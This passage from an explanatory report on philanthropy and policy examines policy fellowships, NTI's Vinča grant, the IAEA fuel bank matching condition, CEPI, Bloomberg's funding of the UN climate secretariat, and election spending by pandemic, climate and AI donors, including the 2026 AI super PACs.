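Over 90% of Horizon's alumni have moved into full-time policy and government jobs, according to its 2026 call. That figure includes jobs at think tanks, so the share on a public payroll must be lower. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, each invited a fellow they had hosted to continue working in government. Some fellows would have gone into government without Horizon. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors written when Horizon had placed just over 50 people, concluded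 that it was too early to be confident about the effect on careers, though the fellows interviewed for it said Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service.

Rising fellowship pay could make it harder for fellows to move onto government salaries. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that a fellowship shouldn't pay so much that it attracts people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. Pay for a standard fellow was $105,000 then and is $130,000 for 2027. In July 2026 Horizon also advertised an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places experienced people in executive branch offices as quickly as possible. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists pay of $170,000 to $200,000 or more, and at least $250,000 for senior fellows.

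Federal pay scales top out at about $250,000, according to America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. So an agency that wanted to keep a senior fellow would usually have to offer a pay cut. High fellowship pay may be sensible in an emergency, when government needs experts within weeks and can't raise its own salaries, but it is a poor way to build a permanent staff.

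Who pays an adviser matters more here than who formally employs them. In 2021 Jason Matheny, then a White House official, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy gave the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan came on an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary every month, according to documents obtained by the Washington Examiner. His case is often cited as an example of a donor's reach because he became one of the main architects of the limits on chip exports to China. Buchanan said that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

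Open Philanthropy had funded the centre where Buchanan worked before he joined the government, but not his time in the White House. If it had stopped giving to Georgetown in 2022, the White House could have kept paying him. The National Science Foundation uses the same law on a far larger scale. According to Cruz's letter, the foundation asked Congress for money to help support 1,630 IPA positions. It has borrowed scientists this way for decades, and its budget pays for replacements when their terms end.

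When a donor pays a fellow's entire salary, the host office has no such budget after the fellow leaves. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that fellowships were not a long-term solution and that government needed the capacity "in-house, permanently". Horizon's alumni figures show whether people stay in the field. To show whether the capacity stays in government, Horizon would have to count how many former host offices now pay for an AI or biotechnology specialist from their own budgets, and how many still do after the original fellow has moved on.

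## Private money for public programmes

Donors sometimes pay for a public programme itself. They have helped move bomb material out of a poorly guarded reactor, stock a uranium reserve and keep a United Nations office running.

*Seed funding* is private money that starts an activity which governments later take over funding. *Substitution* is private money that pays for a public function in place of the state, without a later handover. The two can look identical when the donor pays, because they differ in what governments do afterwards. Some donors try to make sure their money acts as seed funding by refusing to pay until governments have contributed their own.

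### Ted Turner and the uranium at Vinča

The media businessman Ted Turner became interested in nuclear weapons after a television report that the United States and Russia still kept large numbers of them ready for prompt launch. In January 2001 he and Sam Nunn, by then a former senator, founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2011) reports that Turner committed $250 million in AOL stock, which NTI planned to spend over about five years before closing. The stock collapsed, and NTI nearly had to close early. Other donors, including the investor Warren Buffett and Carnegie itself, kept it running.

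NTI's largest early grant went to the Vinča Institute near Belgrade, Yugoslavia (now Serbia). The institute's main reactor had been out of service since 1984, but the institute held 48 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80%, which is usable in a bomb. US officials said publicly that this was enough for two and a half bombs. *Project Vinca* (Bleek 2003), which is based largely on interviews with officials, explains that this estimate assumed a sophisticated design. A cruder bomb, which terrorists would probably have attempted, would have needed nearly all of the uranium.

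The State Department was willing to pay for the uranium's removal, but Yugoslav officials would not give it up unless someone also helped with 2.4 tonnes of used reactor fuel at the site. In July 2001 Debra Cagan, the State Department official in charge, asked NTI for $5 million towards that job and wanted an answer within a week. Turner first asked, "Why can't the government pay for this?" Cagan explained that US programmes could fund work only on things that could produce weapons, and the used fuel did not qualify. NTI's Laura Holgate told RFE/RL (2002) that Congress typically barred agencies from spending non-proliferation money on anything that looked environmental. NTI agreed to the request in five days.

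The money was essential to the deal. In February 2002 US negotiators offered $700,000 for the uranium, under orders not to discuss a wider package, and left Belgrade after two days without a deal. Holgate met the Serbian science minister a few days later, and the two sides reached an agreement in principle. On 22 August a convoy took the uranium to Belgrade airport, with two decoy convoys on other routes and 1,200 armed guards, and a plane flew it to Russia. The State Department spent about $2 million, according to Arms Control Today's *International Operation Removes Uranium From Serbia*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, managed NTI's $5 million and offered about $2 million of its own.

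Doubts later arose about whether US law had prevented the government from paying for the clean-up. The State Department fund that paid for the removal had authority to act despite "any other provision of law". One official told Bleek that the government could "absolutely" have paid for the clean-up, but probably not in time. Others worried about the precedent, or about spending a small fund on environmental work. In autumn 2002 senior officials assured congressional staff that they had all the authority and money they needed. Holgate was "flabbergasted", because NTI had paid on the strength of the government telling it the opposite. The assurances also made it harder for NTI to persuade Congress to clarify the law.

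NTI's grant therefore substituted for public money, though for a good reason. It helped get the uranium out quickly, but it also meant officials did not have to find out whether they could pay for the next clean-up themselves. The clean-up at Vinča went slowly. The IAEA had spent only about $500,000 by late summer 2003, and the used fuel did not leave for Russia until 2010.

A larger federal programme followed on 26 May 2004, when the US energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, launched the Global Threat Reduction Initiative to secure or remove dangerous nuclear and radioactive material around the world. It brought together six existing programmes (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). According to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2008), which ran the programme, its largest shipment was 268 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, removed from a site in the former East Germany in December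 2006. This was more than five times the amount at Vinča. Nunn welcomed the programme as an effort to close a gap that NTI had identified in 2001 (*Statement of Sam Nunn regarding Global Threat Reduction Initiative*).

Vinča may have helped bring about the programme by showing officials what such deals required, but it probably wasn't decisive. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made stolen bomb material a much more urgent worry. Government was also already paying for removals without NTI. Within a week of the Vinča flight, the IAEA was describing a similar operation planned for Uzbekistan, and the officials involved had not asked NTI to help. NNSA's *Department Of Energy Launches New Global Threat Reduction Initiative* (2004) lists three more removals in the eight months before the launch, totalling another 48 kilograms.

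### What a matching condition buys

NTI did not require any government to match its $5 million. For a project ten times as expensive, Buffett insisted on a *matching condition*, meaning that he would pay only if governments or others contributed a stated amount.

A donor who promises money only if governments also contribute lets them decide whether the project happens, and may have to keep the money available for years. In return, the donor learns whether governments want the project enough to pay for it. Governments get the project at a discount, paying two-thirds of the price if the donor gives $1 for every $2 of public money.

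A shared target can also reassure a government that it won't pay for a project that is never finished. A finance minister might give the last $10 million towards a uranium reserve but refuse to give the first $10 million, because the reserve may never exist. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the others, which is why donors set deadlines. But a deadline works only if governments believe the donor will enforce it, and a donor who still wants the project will be tempted to extend it.

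The condition protects the donor's money if governments refuse to pay. It gives no protection if they would have paid for the whole project anyway. Let $p$ be the chance that the project would have gone ahead without the donor, $q$ the chance with the donor's offer, and $D$ the sum on offer. The donor spends $qD$ on average and raises the chance of success by $q-p$, so the average cost to the donor of each additional project is

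$$\frac{qD}{q-p}.$$

Suppose a donor offers $50 million for a project, payable only if governments also contribute, and the project then has a 50% chance of going ahead. If it had a 20% chance without the donor, the donor's expected cost per additional project is about $83 million. If it had a 45% chance, the cost is $500 million. Governments would meet the condition equally often in both cases, and the donor could claim the same two-to-one match of public to private money. That ratio is therefore poor evidence of a donor's effect.

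To judge a donor's influence, it helps to know what governments were doing before the offer and whether they paid for similar projects that no donor supported. It also matters whether the matching money was new, because a ministry can meet a matching requirement by relabelling money it had already planned to spend, especially if the project covers something broad like "global health".

### The nuclear fuel bank

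Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, less than 5% of which is the type that sustains a chain reaction. The plants that make it can also make uranium for bombs. A country that fears foreign suppliers will cut it off has a legitimate reason to build such a plant, but a future government could use the plant for weapons. A *fuel bank* is a reserve of low-enriched uranium that the country could buy from in an emergency, instead of building its own plant.

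The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called for a new approach along these lines in 2003. About a dozen proposals followed over the next four years, according to Rauf (2015), who coordinated the IAEA's work on fuel supply until 2012. Governments had discussed the general idea for decades without acting on it.

Buffett had told Nunn to bring him "a big idea" for reducing nuclear danger. In September 2006 Nunn announced in Vienna that NTI would contribute $50 million of Buffett's money towards an IAEA-owned bank of low-enriched uranium, on condition that member states gave another $100 million and the IAEA approved the plan within two years. Holgate recalled in NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank* that the match was "critical" to Buffett, who wanted countries to do more than express support.

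| Contributor | Pledge | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NTI, with Buffett's money | $50 million | September 2006 |
| United States | about $50 million | December 2007 |
| Norway | $5 million | between December 2007 and March 2009 |
| United Arab Emirates | $10 million | between December 2007 and March 2009 |
| European Union | up to €25 million | between December 2007 and March 2009 |
| Kuwait | $10 million | March 2009 |

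The European pledge was worth more than $30 million at the time, so Kuwait's money took the total past $100 million, six months after the original deadline. Buffett agreed to three one-year extensions because NTI's staff could show progress, and the third was still running when the IAEA approved the plan.

#### Countries that feared losing the right to enrich

Raising the money was easier than getting the IAEA's approval. In June 2009 several developing countries on its 35-member board opposed both the plan and a Russian proposal for a similar reserve at Angarsk in Siberia. They feared the bank was a first step towards limiting the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. They had grounds for suspicion, because President George W. Bush's 2004 version of the idea had required countries to "renounce" enrichment, as Horner and Meier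 recall in *Talks on Fuel Bank Stalled at IAEA*. All the proposals had also come from countries that supplied fuel or hoped to, while the intended customers were mostly indifferent or critical. Some board members disputed the premise that enrichment plants were dangerous.

Under the final plan, using the bank "shall not require giving up the right" to develop a national fuel industry. NTI also left the eligibility rules and location to the IAEA. When the board met on 3 December 2010, two of NTI's leaders sat in an empty office elsewhere in the building and listened to an audio feed. They had passes for the meeting but stayed away because they worried that members would resent a private group intruding.

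The board approved the bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. A year earlier it had approved the Angarsk reserve by 23 votes to eight. The country-by-country record in Horner, *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, suggests that the eight opponents had not been won over. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained on the bank, Pakistan was absent, and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the board. India and Kenya, which had abstained on the Angarsk reserve, voted for the bank.

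The suspicion continued after the vote. Ta (2012), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, admitted having wrongly believed that customers would have to give up enrichment, and said that most people at nuclear policy seminars in developing countries still believed it. Ta also doubted that the rules would last, because powerful supplier countries had changed other nuclear trade rules when it suited them. The critics had a point even under the rules as written, because a country that can rely on a fuel bank finds it harder to argue that it needs its own enrichment plant, as NTI intended.

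#### From the vote to the fuel

Kazakhstan was the only country to offer a site, and the IAEA accepted in 2011. The two then took nearly three and a half years to negotiate terms. Rauf blames inexperience on both sides as well as the IAEA's demands. Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed an agreement on 27 August 2015, under which Kazakhstan would build the storage facility at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, pay the storage costs and charge the IAEA a rent of one euro a year.

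The first 32 cylinders of uranium, from the French company Orano, arrived on 17 October 2019, according to the IAEA. Another 28, from Kazakhstan's state company Kazatomprom, completed the 90-tonne stock on 10 December, more than 13 years after Nunn's announcement and nine years after the vote. Buffett's conditions required governments to pay for and approve the bank, but gave NTI no way to make them finish it faster. Rauf complained in 2015 that the contributors were not even insisting on detailed spending plans.

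No country has drawn on the bank, as far as public reports show. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports, citing the plant, that nobody had requested the reserve since it opened, and The Times of Central Asia still gave the stock as 90 tonnes in 2026. The bank serves as insurance, so going unused doesn't make it a failure. The uranium also keeps for many years, so much of the money is still held as usable uranium.

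A better test is whether any country decided against enrichment because the bank existed, and NTI's history doesn't name one. The United Arab Emirates ruled out enrichment, but as part of its own nuclear policy, and it helped to pay for the bank. The reserve is also too small to help much if several countries lost their suppliers at once. It can refuel one large reactor three times, while the commercial market supplies more than 380 such reloads a year.

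#### Would governments have paid anyway?

Governments paid for other reserves without Buffett's money. Russia funded the one at Angarsk, which opened in 2010, and the United States, which had been promoting assured fuel supplies since 2004, set up its own in 2011. Some kind of backup would therefore very probably have existed without NTI, and much sooner than the Kazakh bank did.

But Russia and the United States each kept their reserve on their own soil. A country that worries about political pressure from suppliers has more reason to trust uranium that the IAEA owns, and there is little sign that anyone was about to pay for that before Buffett's offer in September 2006. A 2007 bill in Congress would have authorised $50 million for the bank, the same amount Buffett had offered, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Five contributors then paid into a project that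 had been only a proposal. The offer therefore probably did create the IAEA's bank, but its benefit is only what the bank adds to the national reserves, which is much smaller than the benefit of having a reserve at all.

The private money for the bank was much like seed funding, since public money supplied two-thirds of the initial cost and a public body owns the result. The handover isn't complete, though. According to Jawerth, in *Fully Stocked and Operational*, the original $150 million was meant to cover costs only until 2036, and the bank will need more funding after that.

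### CEPI's public and private money

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pays for research on vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics. Its founders wanted to avoid a repeat of the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, which killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. Scientists had developed a promising vaccine years earlier, but nobody had tested it in people, partly because companies saw little profit in it.

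CEPI launched in January 2017 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, with $460 million from Germany, Japan, Norway, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust. The two foundations promised $100 million each, or 43% of the total. Governments and foundations later pledged about $1.5 billion for CEPI's 2022–2026 programme at a summit in London. Gates and Wellcome had promised $150 million each, about a fifth of that sum. Their share fell because governments had increased their contributions much faster.

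This is what successful seed funding should look like, but it is hard to know how much the foundations' early money contributed, because COVID-19 would have made any government more interested in vaccines in 2022 than in 2017. Still, CEPI had backed its first COVID-19 vaccine projects in January 2020, before most governments had grasped the danger, so they had a working organisation to fund. The three governments that had paid from the start could also regard it as partly their own.

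However, governments had not taken over the whole cost. CEPI had asked for $3.5 billion and secured less than half of that in London. The amount of public money is a better measure of whether governments are taking over the funding than the foundations' share, because that share will rise if governments cut their aid budgets, even if neither foundation gives more.

### Bloomberg and the UN climate secretariat

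The UN climate secretariat organises the annual climate negotiations and handles countries' emissions reports. Governments fund its core budget on a fixed scale, and the US share is a little over a fifth. In June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own climate targets. Michael Bloomberg promised the secretariat up to $15 million to replace lost American money. In April 2018 he said he would pay $4.5 million to cover that year's shortfall.

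The United States resumed its support under President Biden. When Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in January 2025, Bloomberg announced within days that his foundation and other American funders would again cover the US share.

These payments substituted for US government funding. The secretariat already existed, so Bloomberg wasn't testing an idea for governments to adopt, and the US government had not promised to resume paying. It resumed in 2021 because Biden had won the election, not because of anything in Bloomberg's offer.

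There is a good case for paying anyway. The US share is only several million dollars a year, which is trivial to Bloomberg but a large part of the small secretariat's budget. If the secretariat loses a fifth of its core funding, it may have to dismiss experienced staff and delay work that every other country relies on. If a later president wants to rejoin, keeping those staff will have been much cheaper than replacing them. The first gap lasted only a few years, and Bloomberg's money helped the secretariat get through it.

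Such gifts may make it easier for governments to withdraw. A government has a reason to keep paying for a service it values, because the service will deteriorate if it stops. A donor who replaces the money removes that reason. Legislators may then decide that the budget line is unnecessary, and other governments may come to expect a billionaire to pay in their place too.

This worry probably applies less to Trump than to other leaders. He was hostile to the UN's climate work, so damage to the secretariat would have done little to deter him, and the saving was far too small to drive the decision. Bloomberg's money may even have prevented damage that he wanted. Private money is more likely to tempt a government to withhold funding if it likes the secretariat but would prefer someone else to pay.

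Bloomberg could have reduced the risk with a matching condition, offering part of the missing money only if other governments raised their own contributions. But if they had refused, he would have had to either drop the condition or let the secretariat shrink. A donor can much more credibly threaten to withhold money from a uranium reserve that does not exist yet than from an organisation that already has staff to pay.

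In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave the 1992 climate convention as well. The withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice, and the United States will then no longer owe a share of the secretariat's budget. If Bloomberg keeps paying, he will do so as a private donor, and a future American government will have to rejoin the convention before it has a share to resume paying.

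## Lobbying and election money

Bloomberg's gifts kept the UN climate secretariat running while a president refused to pay for it, but they couldn't change who was president. Other donors have tried to influence who holds office and what officials do by hiring lobbyists, giving to candidates and buying advertisements. Donors have spent tens of millions of dollars this way on each of pandemics, climate change and AI, mostly with disappointing results.

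### Access, survival and warnings

Political donations can get a donor a meeting with officials. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a liberal group asked 191 congressional offices to meet local people who had given to campaigns. The group chose at random whether to describe the visitors as donors or only as constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. A meeting may be what a donor needs most if officials have never thought about the risk in question, though it does not guarantee a vote.

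Donors who want access usually give to people who are certain to win. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists gifts from AI companies and executives in the 2026 elections. They include more than $100,000 each for the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, who both held safe seats.

Money may also help an ally survive a close election, although this is harder. In 2018 Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and estimated that its average persuasive effect in general elections was about zero. Most voters already know which party they prefer. Campaigns had more success in primaries, where the candidates belong to the same party and voters know less about them. Few of the experiments tested television, on which super PACs spend heavily, so the finding is only a rough guide to the effect of super PAC spending.

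A donor can also attack one politician to warn the others. In 2024 Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, spent $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who lost his Senate seat. Piper thinks Fairshake's campaigns probably made many other candidates reluctant to propose rules for cryptocurrency (*The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, 2026). If so, deterring them mattered far more than defeating Brown. But nobody can count the bills that legislators were too afraid to write, and a warning works only if politicians believe the money caused the defeat.

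Funding a super PAC exposes a donor more than a research grant does. Carnegie could stay in the background of the Nunn-Lugar debate because it hadn't asked anyone to vote for or against a candidate. A super PAC must report its donors, and it supports or opposes particular candidates. Those it attacks have good reason to tell voters who is paying and what the donors might want. The donors also can't say they only want better evidence, as a donor to a university can, because the super PAC's spending shows whom they want in office.

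Disclosure isn't complete, because a super PAC can take money from a non-profit or company whose own backers remain private.

### Sam Bankman-Fried's pandemic campaign

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a supporter of effective altruism, tried several of these methods at once. His brother Gabe ran Guarding Against Pandemics, a group that lobbied Congress to spend more on pandemic prevention. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Guarding Against Pandemics* lists 13 outside lobbyists named in one set of filings for the group. Twelve had worked in Congress, seven of them as chiefs of staff. They lobbied on spending bills, a proposed moratorium on some risky virus research, and the PREVENT Pandemics Act, a bill to reorganise the government's pandemic preparations.

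The group also wanted to give money directly to sympathetic candidates. Federal law allows one person to give at most $5,000 a year to a political action committee for that purpose, so Bankman-Fried's fortune was little help. In 2021 the group asked other effective altruists for small donations.

#### Why Congress cut the $30 billion

In March 2021 President Biden proposed spending $30 billion over four years to prepare for future pandemics. By September his administration had a longer plan costing about $65 billion. Guarding Against Pandemics wanted Congress to put a large first payment into Build Back Better, a spending bill that Democrats could pass without Republican votes. The group bought two rounds of advertising, each costing at least $100,000, to support the request.

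Democrats had only 50 senators and needed all of them to pass the Build Back Better Act. Joe Manchin of West Virginia thought the bill was too expensive, and its planned cost fell from $3.5 trillion to roughly $2 trillion before he rejected it in December 2021. Its funding for pandemic preparedness had also shrunk. The Inflation Reduction Act, which replaced the bill in August 2022, included none of that funding.

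Accounts from people close to the negotiations suggest why. A former senior official in the Biden administration reportedly said that the White House couldn't fight effectively for the money because constituents weren't asking their representatives for it. Gabe Bankman-Fried reportedly told a conference that Democratic leaders had asked members of Congress for their top three issues, to find out what they could cut without a backlash, and that few or none had named pandemic preparedness. Both accounts are second-hand, but they are consistent with each other and with Olson's theory.

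This happened during the COVID-19 pandemic, even though the problem was obvious and the administration had a detailed proposal and allies in Congress. The request had to compete with child care, health insurance and climate programmes, all of which had organised supporters, in a bill that was getting smaller. It was also 75 times the $400 million in the Nunn-Lugar law, which had needed no new money. Legislators may also have felt that they had already paid for pandemics when they approved $1.9 trillion in COVID relief in March 2021.

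A donor can hire well-connected lobbyists within weeks, but building a group of voters who will complain when Congress cuts a programme takes much longer. Guarding Against Pandemics appealed directly to voters in Denver, where it funded a ballot measure to pay for pandemic research with a marijuana tax, but they rejected the measure by a wide margin in November 2021.

Changes that cost little fared better. Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act in December 2022 as part of a larger spending law. The act created a permanent White House office for pandemic policy. The group had lobbied on the bill, but senators from both parties had written it, and there is no good evidence of how much the lobbying mattered.

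#### Carrick Flynn's primary

In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried gave about $27 million to Protect Our Future, a super PAC that said it would support candidates who took pandemics seriously. The PAC spent more than $10 million on one Democratic primary, in a new congressional district in Oregon, where it backed Carrick Flynn. Flynn had studied risks from AI and pandemics at Oxford and Georgetown and had never held office.

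House Majority PAC, the House Democratic leadership's super PAC, spent about $1 million more to support Flynn, although it usually stayed out of contested primaries. Bankman-Fried had recently given it $6 million. Rival candidates protested together, and reporters began asking what a cryptocurrency billionaire wanted from a seat in Oregon.

Flynn came second in May with about 18% of the vote, half the share of the winner, the state legislator Andrea Salinas. Protect Our Future spent roughly $800 for each of his approximately 13,000 votes. The advertisements probably made him much better known, since unknown first-time candidates do not normally beat several local politicians, but they also made his donor an issue.

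Protect Our Future did better with more conventional candidates. It spent about $1 million or $2 million each on Lucy McBath in Georgia, Valerie Foushee in North Carolina and Maxwell Frost in Florida, and all three won. McBath was already in Congress and Foushee was a state senator with other large outside groups behind her, so these victories don't show that Bankman-Fried's money was decisive. The wins gave him some claim on the attention of future members of Congress, but he had little time to use it because FTX collapsed in November 2022. Prosecutors later said he had used customers' money for political donations.

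### Tom Steyer, the Koch pledge and the climate counter-movement

Tom Steyer, a former hedge fund manager, had spent far more on climate in 2014. He put about $74 million into that year's elections, mostly through his super PAC, NextGen Climate Action, and was the largest publicly reported donor of the cycle. He had hoped to raise another $50 million from other people, but they gave much less.

NextGen concentrated on seven races. The candidates it backed won Senate seats in Michigan and New Hampshire and the governorship of Pennsylvania. They lost Senate races in Colorado and Iowa and governor's races in Florida and Maine. Republicans did very well across the country that year, so Steyer's money may have helped the losing candidates, but not enough for them to win. The wins are also hard to credit to him, because the winners in Michigan and Pennsylvania had comfortable leads.

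NextGen's advertisements were often about issues other than climate change. In Iowa, it attacked the Republican candidate, Joni Ernst, over jobs moving overseas. This made sense if voters cared more about jobs, but even if Ernst had lost, other politicians would have learned little about whether campaigning on climate change wins votes.

Charles and David Koch, whose company refined oil, founded the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity. In 2008 the group began asking politicians to sign a pledge to oppose any climate legislation that would increase government revenue overall. Mayer (2013) reported in the *New Yorker* article *Koch Pledge Tied to Congressional Climate Inaction* that 411 officeholders had signed, including 76 of the 85 Republicans who had entered the House after the 2010 election.

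A signature costs the donor almost nothing, but it makes changing position later politically risky for the signer, because a primary opponent can quote the pledge. The pledge allowed a carbon tax that returned all the money to citizens, but few signers used this exception. The Kochs also had an easier task than Steyer. They wanted Congress to do nothing, which 41 senators could ensure, while he needed a House majority, 60 senators and a willing president to pass a law.

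It is less clear that the pledge or the Kochs' money changed any votes. Mayer found that Koch Industries' political action committee had given to 57 (75%) of the 76 new members who signed. That share means little without knowing how often the committee gave to Republicans who did not sign, and only nine of the new Republicans did not. Many signers would have opposed a carbon tax anyway. The pledge probably mattered most a few years later, when it discouraged Republicans who might otherwise have compromised.

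In *Institutionalizing Delay* (2014), the sociologist Robert Brulle examined 91 organisations that opposed action on climate change, including think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations. Between 2003 and 2010, their combined income for all purposes averaged just over $900 million a year. The Heritage Foundation, for example, also worked on taxes, welfare and defence. People often overstate the opposition's funding by misquoting the study, and some newspapers reported the total as the amount spent on fighting climate policy.

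Brulle could trace only about $64 million a year, or 7% of the total, to particular foundations, and those grants, like the total, were not all for climate work. Nisbet's estimate of $259 million for such opponents in 2009 covered only climate and energy. The two researchers studied different sets of organisations, but most of the gap probably comes from what they counted.

### The AI super PACs in 2026

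Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation, with a single national framework that overrides state AI laws. Public First began a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. The two disagree less than their ads suggest. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that both support some regulation. It also reports that the head of Public First Action, the non-profit behind Public First's super PACs, would accept a national law in place of state ones if it were comprehensive enough.

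News reports often describe the contest as OpenAI against Anthropic, which blurs the difference between a company and the people who own or run it. Leading the Future's largest known donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors, but they gave as individuals. The published lists of major donors include Andreessen and Horowitz's firm and the AI company Perplexity, but not OpenAI.

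Anthropic itself had donated $40 million to Public First Action by July. Anthropic (2026) says that the money is for public education and policy work and cannot be used to influence any candidate's election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network. Anthropic's employees can also give up to $5,000 a year each to a company PAC that supports candidates of both parties.

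The restriction on Anthropic's gift matters, but the gift could still increase election spending indirectly. If Public First Action had planned to spend $15 million of other donors' money on public education, it could use Anthropic's money for that and move the $15 million to elections. Outsiders can't check whether this happened, because Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors.

Leading the Future isn't fully transparent either. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation, says that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations and that a watchdog group alleges this broke disclosure rules.

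Estimates of how much each side raised vary by source. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later WYSU (2026), a public radio station, put the total at more than $75 million. The higher figure comes from the network itself and includes affiliates such as a state committee in Florida, which may explain some of the difference. Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, before Anthropic gave it a second $20 million.

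Actual spending was lower. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $79 million from all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, with $50.2 million benefiting Democrats and $28.8 million benefiting Republicans. Without Alex Bores's primary, the totals for the two parties would have been similar. White appears to count attacks on a Democrat in a primary as benefiting the other Democrats, so spending both for and against Bores is included in the Democratic total.

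#### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, helped write the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of powerful AI models. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan, and Leading the Future made him its main target. The group supported the final RAISE Act, which the governor had weakened, but objected to the tougher version Bores had wanted.

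By February the network had spent $1.1 million on attacks, and Public First had responded with $450,000 in support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Spending then grew greatly, and published accounts disagree on the totals. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the highest figure.

| Account | For Bores | Against Bores | Total |
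|---|---|---|---|
| Rogelberg | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million |
| Stan | about $15 million | over $8.1 million | about $23 million |
| Sledge | not given separately | not given separately | $21.3 million |

Almost all the disagreement is about how much was spent in support of Bores. Rogelberg includes all the super PACs that favour AI safety, while Stan counts only Public First and Sledge counts only the two main networks. If the attacks cost $8.1 million, Sledge's total leaves about $13 million in support of Bores, still less than Stan's figure. All three agree that his supporters spent much more than Leading the Future did.

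Bores lost narrowly in June to Micah Lasher, a fellow assembly member who won with 39% of the vote. Leading the Future had paid for that result but got little else it wanted, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he said he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company. Lasher had been the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him.

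Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the attacks had helped Bores. Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. But Public First and its allies then spent at least $13 million promoting him, which could explain the rise just as well. Polls taken between the first attacks and the first supportive advertisements would help separate the two effects.

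The campaign was a weak warning to other politicians, who have little to fear if they don't expect a similar attack. A news report reposted by Encode AI quotes a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy, who thought the group was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, won his election after openly criticising AI super PACs. The White House had opposed his AI bill.

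Public First also failed to show that writing a tough AI law leads to higher office, but it did show that the law's author could expect millions of dollars in support if the industry attacked him. This may reassure others considering similar laws.

#### The November results

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and most of the Republicans whom AI groups had backed in close races lost, regardless of which side the groups were on. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives results for several races in which the networks had spent money.

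| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4 million to $5 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | Buckhout won the primary but lost in November |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques won the primary but lost in November |
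| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won both |

The South Carolina figure is nearly $4.1 million according to White and $4.8 million according to Stan. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". A separate conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, supported Republican Senate candidates who lost in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas.

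Republicans also lost many close races in which no AI group had spent anything, so these defeats don't show that the money was useless. The networks had also done most of their spending months earlier. Sledge found that they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future finished the cycle with more than $20 million unspent.

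If AI money changed the result of any election, it was probably a primary. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reports that Public First spent $1.6 million in North Carolina to support Foushee, whom Bankman-Fried's super PAC had helped four years earlier. She led by little more than 1,000 votes and kept her nomination. The money was decisive if it switched just over 500 voters from her main opponent to her, at a cost of about $3,000 each. That is plausible, though Foushee was already in Congress and had other advantages.

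### Why a high win rate proves little

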